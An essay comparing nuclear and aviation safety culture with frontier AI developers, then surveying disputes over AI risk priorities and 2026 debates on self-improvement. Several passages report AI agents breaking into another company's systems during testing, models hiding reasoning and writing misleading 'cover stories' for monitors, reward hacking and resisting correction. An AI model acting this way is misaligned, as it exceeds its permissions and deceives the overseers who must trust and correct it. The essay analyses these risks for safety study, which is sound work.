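On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. When the system signaled the valve to close, its control-room light went out, so the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The building around the reactor contained nearly all the radiation, and most later studies found no clear harm to residents' health.

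In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency water, but they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged his colleagues in writing to send plants clearer instructions. The company had still not sent them eighteen months later, when the operators at Three Mile Island needed them.

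President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. Its members concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems". The problems they found extended beyond the operators to the plant's management, its suppliers and the NRC, and to how little these organisations told one another.

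Nuclear plants had run for years with no evidence that they had hurt a member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had grown into a conviction, which witnesses repeatedly called a "mindset". Engineers had thoroughly studied the worst equipment failures they could think of. Their main example was a break in a huge pipe, which happens so fast that machines have to deal with it. Three Mile Island began with a small failure, a kind they had studied much less. Small failures develop slowly, and the operators have to work out what is happening.

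The President's Commission also thought that the regulations had become so long and complex that companies equated compliance with safety. It wanted a new regulator with strict standards but did not expect those standards to be enough, so it also recommended that the industry "dramatically change its attitudes" and police standards of its own. It noted that it had examined only part of the industry.

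### Peer inspection, ratings and insurance

The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. Members fund it through dues, and their senior executives sit on its board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still enforces the law, while INPO's job is to hold plants to a higher standard than the law requires.

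About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant. Many of them are on loan from other companies' plants. They study the plant's records, watch people at work, and observe how operators handle emergencies in a simulator. They then grade the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The company's chief executive hears the results in person and must commit to specific corrections, which the next team checks.

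INPO does not publish the grades, but once a year its president gathers the chief executives in private and tells them every plant's grade. Executives whose plants have poor grades have to explain themselves. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of a large electricity company, said he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

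Companies also pay less to insure plants with good grades. They insure their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can read INPO's evaluations. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, and a suspended member would struggle to insure its plant. By 2007 INPO had never had to suspend one.

INPO lacked this influence at first. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on duty. INPO met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent it critical letters, but was not satisfied with the response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Private criticism from peers had failed for more than two years before it succeeded, after a regulator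 had closed the plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president, Jim Ellis, said in 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them.

Companies accepted all this because, after Three Mile Island, they had come to believe that an accident at one plant would damage every other owner. In Morris's words, they knew that "we sink or swim together". *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, found that each company had acted in isolation before the accident.

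Devanney's blog post *why is inpo far more effective than* gives a financial reason. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation if an accident elsewhere costs more than the damaged plant's insurance will pay. This can only be part of the explanation, because in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, a small sum compared with the cost of a plant. Owners stood to lose far more if the public and the government turned against nuclear power. They could also teach one another how to run their reactors without losing customers, because most of them were local monopolies at the time.

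Plants performed much better in the years that followed. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 typical output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO was reporting on its own industry, however, and there is no comparison group. In the same period the NRC tightened its rules, and companies improved their control rooms and training. The figures also show that safety and profit usually went together, because a reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown.

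### Davis-Besse and the return of complacency

Safety and profit conflict when someone has to shut down a working reactor to look for a problem that may not exist. By the 1990s some plants were handling this conflict badly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Millstone, in Connecticut, and Davis-Besse as the two most egregious cases of the previous two decades. At Millstone, many unresolved safety problems came to light in the mid-1990s. Staff there had been moving used fuel out of a reactor sooner than its licence allowed, which shortened refuelling.

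The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. The industry had known this since the 1980s. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the industry concluded in 1993 that staff would notice a leak before the acid could do serious damage, and the NRC agreed.

In 2001, after another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they didn't need to. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February.

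In March, a tube that workers were repairing tipped sideways. The acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch-thick steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the reactor's water. Its designers had never meant it to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

For years, acid deposits had clogged air filters, coated the cooling equipment and piled up on the lid, where staff photographed them in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the NRC's own inspectors at the plant had seen some of these warning signs without understanding them. The NRC rated the operator a "good performer" while the lid was probably corroding, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC also underestimated the risk of waiting until February,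 and even its estimate was higher than the level it normally accepted.

Dishonesty was part of the failure. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove the subsidiary's employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A jury convicted two men of concealing information.

In a confidential report to its members, leaked to the *New York Times*, INPO blamed the damage at Davis-Besse on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). INPO had managers at every American plant discuss the case, and it has since called the event "a defining moment" for the industry. The NRC also traced the damage to a weak safety culture and changed its inspections to look for signs of one. CBS News reported that GAO still criticised the agency for not requiring plant owners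 to cultivate a safety culture. In 2010 staff at Davis-Besse found new cracks in the tubes, this time early, because the NRC had made the inspection compulsory.

Davis-Besse had belonged to INPO throughout. It had peer evaluations, simulator drills, government inspectors on site and staff who worked beside the reactor every day. None of this prevented the damage. The industry's figures had improved for two decades, and they seem to have reassured people much as the clean record before 1979 had.

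### Confidential reports of near misses

Airlines faced the problem of unshared warnings a few years before the nuclear industry. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the information with other airlines.

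In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting people to report such incidents. Nobody sent a report in the first six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union objected to having pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them and suspend their licences. It proposed that the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' careers, collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

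According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the sender with questions. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They return the strip with the sender's name on it as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify the sender, and eventually destroy the original. If the report describes an immediate hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can fix it. They add the most useful reports to a public database.

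In return, the FAA won't fine or suspend a pilot for a violation if it was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It may still record that the pilot broke a rule. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or events that show a pilot to be incompetent. The rule puts just culture in writing, so pilots can work out beforehand whether it will protect them.

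NASA received about 400 reports a month when the programme began and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784 by the end of that year. When the millionth report arrived in 2012, the programme's director, Linda Connell, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that NASA had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off, landing and other critical phases of flight.

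The system has two limits. NASA cannot make anyone fix a problem. It had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports, and in each case the airport, manufacturer or FAA office decided what to do. The number of reports also cannot measure how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report, and those who have broken a rule have the most to gain from reporting. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the database for a valid statistical sample.

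### Crew resource management

A report can warn other crews months later, but a co-pilot who notices a mistake in flight may have only seconds to speak. In March 1977, on Tenerife, the captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jumbo was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, answered that it was and continued the take-off. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. In December 1978, a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a fault in the landing gear. His colleagues mentioned the fuel but did not press the point, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people.

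American accident investigators recommended training captains to draw on their crews, and training other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop for airlines on the subject in 1979, and United began the first full programme in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management because it teaches pilots to use everyone and everything available to them.

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich et al., 1999) describes how training in cockpit teamwork developed. The first courses borrowed heavily from management seminars, and some pilots dismissed them as charm school. Later courses concentrated on flying. In this training, a full crew flies a realistic trip in a simulator and deals with a problem without the instructor stepping in. Afterwards they discuss what they said to one another and when, often with a video recording.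 A first officer learns to state a concern, propose an alternative and become more insistent if the captain doesn't respond, though the captain keeps the final decision. The FAA made the training compulsory for airlines in the 1990s.

The training's best-known success came in 1989, when an engine failure destroyed all the hydraulic controls of a United airliner over Iowa. The crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steered it to an airport using only engine power, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain gave much of the credit to the training. More systematic evidence is mixed. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 accounts of such training and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but could not establish whether it reduced accidents. Airline accidents are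 too rare for an easy comparison, and aircraft were improving at the same time. Helmreich and colleagues also found that pilots' attitudes slipped back without refresher courses and that a few pilots never accepted the training.

### Six conditions, compared with AI developers

Six conditions helped these industries to change. Frontier developers meet some of them in part.

| Condition | Nuclear power and aviation | Frontier developers |
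|---|---|---|
| A visible accident that everyone accepts as a failure | Three Mile Island, TWA 514, Tenerife | Partly: serious incidents in 2026, but no disaster |
| Operators exposed to the danger | Pilots fully, plant staff partly | Weakly: most of the harm would fall on other people |
| Frequent feedback | Incident reports, plant grades | Partly: plenty on everyday faults, little on rare disasters |
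| Work that repeats, so staff can drill it | Simulators, checklists | Partly: tests and releases repeat, but each model is new |
| A shared fate across firms | Strong | Uncertain: one firm's accident could hurt all of them or help its rivals |
| A regulator behind the industry body | NRC, FAA | Mostly missing: American developers need no licence |

The most important difference may be that AI developers have no comparable regulator. Philadelphia Electric could tolerate INPO's criticism until the NRC closed its plant. Pilots send reports to NASA partly because doing so can give them immunity from FAA penalties. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and those who report a mistake or a hazard mainly need protection from their own employer. Neither NASA nor the FAA offers pilots that protection.

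Competition is less of an obstacle to sharing safety reports than it seems. Airlines compete for passengers but still learn from one another's near misses, because NASA receives the reports and removes the names. AI developers could also send reports to a neutral body, but keeping them anonymous would be harder. The United States has thousands of aircraft crews but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report came from.

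Manheim's premise about exposure fits pilots, who die with their passengers, but it fits nuclear power less well. Three Mile Island killed no one at the plant, and the executives who founded INPO were in no physical danger. They feared for their companies, and INPO's grades and insurance premiums sustained that fear between accidents. An industry or a government can create this kind of exposure, so AI developers do not have to wait until their staff are in personal danger to build a safety culture. Physical exposure is also not enough by itself, since the staff at Davis-Besse would have been among the first people harmed by an accident there.

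Manheim was writing in 2023, and events since then have arguably supplied some of what he thought was missing. The outside assessor METR reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. Developers' own staff also work with agents all day. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged that May. An engineer whose agent ignores an instruction learns about it within hours and may see it happen again the same week, which is faster feedback than most nuclear operators get.

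This is a real change, and it makes it hard to argue that AI's risks all lie in the future. But seeing small failures often can make people careless as well as careful. Staff at Davis-Besse often found clogged filters too, and they treated them as a maintenance chore. An engineer who just reruns the task each time an agent exceeds its instructions is doing much the same. Small failures are useful feedback only if it is someone's job to ask what they have in common.

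AI developers could also run routine drills for rare events, as nuclear plants and airlines do, by rehearsing how to withdraw a model or cut off an agent that has escaped its test environment. But people have to choose what to rehearse, and before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry prepared carefully for a burst pipe and neglected the possibility of a stuck valve. AI developers would find this choice harder because they disagree about which dangers matter.

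## Disagreement over which AI risks come first

People who work on AI safety disagree about which risks matter most. Some worry about faulty or biased systems that already hurt people, and others about misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. Others fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. Still others fear that AI will put too much power in a few hands. Manheim's second premise is that a safety culture needs agreement on the risks. If he is right, this disagreement is a serious obstacle for AI developers trying to build one.

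### Four disagreements that people run together

When two engineers argue over whether to spend money on bias or on runaway AI, they may disagree about any of four things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

Staff at an AI developer may disagree about which harms count as safety issues. An engineer may consider discriminatory lending a serious wrong but class it as a fairness or legal issue, and class job losses as an economic one. The label matters because a safety team has staff, a budget and sometimes a say over releases. Anyone who wants to prevent a harm outside that team's remit has to find these elsewhere.

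They may agree on that and still differ over how likely each harm is, which is an unusually hard factual question. Researchers can count wrongful arrests that followed a faulty face match, but for events that have never happened, they have to estimate the probability from tests, analogies and argument.

Engineers who agree on the odds may still weigh a rare catastrophe against common harms differently, and testing a model can't settle the question because it is about values. A simple rule is to multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill, so that a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts the same as one certain death. Some people think this rule undervalues extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from living. Others distrust any rule that lets a tiny probability, which nobody can check, outweigh the suffering of people today.

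People who accept the same risk may still disagree about what to do. Someone who takes loss of control seriously may want companies to stop training stronger models, or to train them quickly for use as a defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but also warned against making it "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

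### The case for each priority

The first argument for prioritizing present harms is that they are certain. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) described how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. For several years the authority used a self-learning model to help choose whom to investigate, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Families fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. Investigators can name the victims of such a system, and a company that repairs one can check whether the repair worked. A company that cannot fix measurable faults is also unlikely to handle those it cannot measure. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from failures in real settings.

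Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks grew more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms. Attention to catastrophic risks therefore does not seem to reduce public concern about immediate harms. It could still lead companies to spend less on addressing those harms, which the experiments did not examine.

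People who put misuse first don't need to speculate about what goals AI systems might have, because criminals, terrorists and hostile states already exist. Many of them are held back by a lack of skill, which a capable model can supply. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. These are the company's own claims, and it said that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so much depends on who gets access first. Attackers also face barriers other than skill. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It killed commuters in Tokyo with a nerve agent, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

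The argument for putting loss of control first starts with the fact that developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. They train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. The model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and can use more computers, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. If it could also tell when people were testing it, the tests would miss the problem, and people might not get another chance to fix it.

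There is some evidence for the early steps. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who said that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The later steps are inference. Cheating on a test shows that a model can exploit a bad test, but not that it would seize computers to avoid correction. Those who take the argument seriously reply that by the time anyone could demonstrate the last step, it would be too late to act.

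Concentration of power would be dangerous even if developers could fully control AI systems, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems did that work, a small group could take or keep power without anyone else's cooperation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, makes a more commercial version of the case in *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and thinks it unwise to hope that an absolute power will be benevolent. In *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner read his essay as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had led the race and restricted access to their technology. A company that is behind has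 an obvious interest in this view, but the view may still be right.

These positions are hard to reconcile because the remedy for one risk can make another worse. If a company publishes a model's weights, it spreads power widely but also gives the model to people who would misuse it. Keeping its best model to itself limits misuse but concentrates power in the company, and does little about loss of control, since a model can misbehave there too.

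### Evidence of the split

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models robust against deliberately misleading inputs. They argued that equating AI safety with preventing extinction puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. A search of peer-reviewed papers will miss some of the work on catastrophic risks, because AI companies and small institutes post much of it online without formal review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found methods that serve several camps. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can help researchers look for bias as well as deception.

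Surveys show that people with similar training disagree widely about how probable the risks are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, while many others gave figures close to zero. Respondents agreed more about nearer dangers, with 86 per cent saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. They answered in late 2023, before most of the events that now dominate the debate, and most of those invited did not reply.

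Some of the disagreement may come from unequal familiarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell roughly into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help AI systems achieve very different goals. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

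The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, is the closest thing the field has to an official summary. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include both unreliable systems and loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as those on jobs. It does not rank them, and it acknowledges that experts differ greatly over how likely loss of control is. But its writers still had to choose which risks to cover. They narrowed the 2026 edition to those that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and bias no longer has its own section, as it did in the 2025 edition.

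### Which risks developers' frameworks name

A developer's safety framework is a more practical guide to its priorities than its executives' speeches, because the framework lists the dangers that can hold up a release. The table compares versions that five companies published in 2025. "Under study" means the company was investigating a danger but had not set a formal threshold for it.

| Risk | OpenAI (April) | Anthropic (May) | Google DeepMind (September) | Meta (February) | xAI (August) |
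|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber attacks | Named | Under study | Named | Named | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Named | Named | Named | Left out | Left out |
| AI that evades human control | Under study | Only in connection with AI research | Named, as early work | Left out | Named |
| Bias, job losses or concentration of power | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

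All five companies listed weapons that could kill many people as a risk. They agreed less about loss of control, and none set a threshold for the harms in the last row. The lists were also unsettled. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI said it would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning that AI adds something to it), and either sudden or impossible to undo. It defined severe as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These tests are reasonable for deciding when to halt a launch, but they exclude almost everything that critics of the industry call a present harm. Bias, for example, causes damage slowly, through many small decisions.

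Companies can still address risks that their frameworks leave out, as when they test for bias and write rules for users under other policies. But a team that handles such a risk has less power to delay a launch than one that can point to a threshold in the framework. Frameworks also become outdated quickly. Meta's 2025 framework left out loss of control, yet by September 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was calling a race towards self-improving AI "one of the riskiest pathways" to it, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

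Governments have begun to set out a common list of risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused.

### Disputes over continued training in November 2026

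In November 2026 the argument moved beyond documents, as companies had to decide whether to keep training stronger models. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought researchers could still solve the problem of control. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared they would put profits first.

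The report cannot show how many employees hold each view, because its sources were anonymous and alarmed employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones. But the companies' replies suggested that the debate was real. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal for internal use directly by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time for better security.

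Much of the disagreement concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If this went fast enough, people might lose the ability to check each step. In June, Anthropic called for AI companies, including itself, to prepare a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On 2 November, it told investors in a filing that it might soon reach the point its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report on the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to foresee earlier accelerations. It did not expect to be able to safely hand the design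 of new models entirely to Claude.

A few days later, METR published a study of Anthropic that the company had commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had removed the most useful evidence from the published version, on the grounds that competitors might copy its methods. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, added that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models were improving, which might explain the gains without any self-improvement.

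In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity accepts the danger but rejects most of the proposed remedies. He would support laws worldwide to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without real human oversight. But he thinks this risk is narrow, that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice, and that fear of it could lead governments to block progress in fields such as medicine.

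OpenAI's leaders took a more cautious public line than that. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no lab had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released its most capable model three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him.

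The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces that actually follow. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's score had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, to below 0.8, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki had not set a first limit, and according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he had not settled what the milestone was or who would verify it. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's remark that publishing the scores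 gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

A limit on perplexity also favors some priorities over others. It restricts how capable a model may become, which suits people who fear loss of control or misuse, but it would not stop a model from discriminating against loan applicants. Critics who fear concentrated power might ask who gets to set the limit.

Google DeepMind and Meta took other positions. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in his company's models. He called being at the frontier "priority zero" but promised to keep people in charge of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Meta said that it would devote most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards self-improvement. On the same day as Pachocki's proposal, Wang, Meta's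 AI chief, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also criticised others in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He wrote after an Anthropic employee claimed that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved maths problem, though nobody had yet checked the proof (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

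Yet in September Wang and Zuckerberg had argued against slowing the development of AI. Zuckerberg thought the market would reward safety, because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. This is a good argument about harms that customers notice, but it is weaker for harms to other people, such as the victims of a cyber attack, and for a model that behaves well until it has the means to do otherwise.

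By the end of November, senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all accepted in public that people could lose control of AI. They disagreed mainly about the remedy, and each tended to favour one that suited his own company. The company leading in automated research wanted everyone to prepare to slow down together, and a company that was behind wanted its rivals to spend their computing power on something else.

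### How two groups can reach opposite rankings

An invented example shows how much the ranking of AI risks can depend on probability alone. Two groups at the same company estimate how many people AI will kill in an average year by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by the deaths it would cause. They agree that loss of control would kill all 8 billion people, that a serious case of misuse would kill 100,000, and that everyday faults kill 500 people a year, but they disagree about how likely the first two are.

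| Risk | Deaths if it happens | Group A's yearly probability | Group A's expected deaths | Group B's yearly probability | Group B's expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 billion | 0.001% | 80,000 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Misuse | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Everyday harms | 500 | Certain | 500 | Certain | 500 |

The two groups rank the risks in opposite order, although both value every life equally and use the same rule. Group A thinks a manager who spends the safety budget on everyday faults is neglecting a danger 160 times as large, while Group B thinks a manager who spends it on loss of control is letting hundreds of people die to save eight.

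Waiting will not settle the disagreement. Group A thinks there is a 99.999 per cent chance that next year will pass without loss of control, and Group B puts the chance slightly higher, so a year without loss of control is very weak evidence for either view. If the true risk stayed constant, someone who initially thought the groups equally likely to be right would need about 110,000 such years to conclude that B was three times as likely as A to be right. For misuse, it would take about 120 years.

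Indirect evidence, such as a model that evades its monitors during a test, is more useful, but it would have to be very strong to change Group B's ranking. Suppose both groups see an incident and agree that it makes loss of control ten times as likely as they had thought. Group B's expected loss from it rises from 8 to 80, which still puts it last on the group's list. Loss of control would reach the top only if Group B put its probability above about 1 in 16 million a year.

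For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group moved far towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, which suggests that they differed more over how soon AI might cause a disaster than over whether it could.

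Agreeing on how to rank the risks would not settle how to spend a budget. Suppose a sum of money could either prevent a tenth of everyday harms or remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of loss of control. By Group A's figures, the first would save 50 lives a year and the second would save 8. Group A could therefore believe that loss of control is by far the largest risk and still spend the money on preventing everyday harms. If its members also counted the future generations that would never exist after extinction, they would probably spend it on reducing the risk of loss of control.

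### Whether a safety culture needs agreement on risks

A practical objection to Manheim's premise is that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about distant ones could make deals to support the same policies for different reasons. They called such a deal an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

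Several safety practices look suitable whichever risks come first. Staff who can report problems without fear will report biased outputs as well as deceptive ones, just as pilots can send reports to NASA without agreeing on whether fatigue or bad charts are the greater threat. Strong containment, which keeps a model and its weights inside systems the company controls, stops a thief from taking the model and makes it harder for the model to act outside those systems. Someone with the authority to stop a launch can use it for any kind of danger.

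The companies' own statements give the objection some support. Asianet Newsable reported that Zuckerberg, who opposes slowing down, has called hiring independent evaluators "industry best practice". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the sceptical OpenAI employee all want people to stay in charge when AI helps to build AI, whatever their other views on self-improvement.

Agreement on risks can also do harm. Before 1979, the nuclear industry agreed to focus on burst pipes and gave less attention to stuck valves. If some engineers at a company worry about bias, some about hackers and some about deception, somebody is more likely to be watching for the problem that occurs, though this helps only if the others listen.

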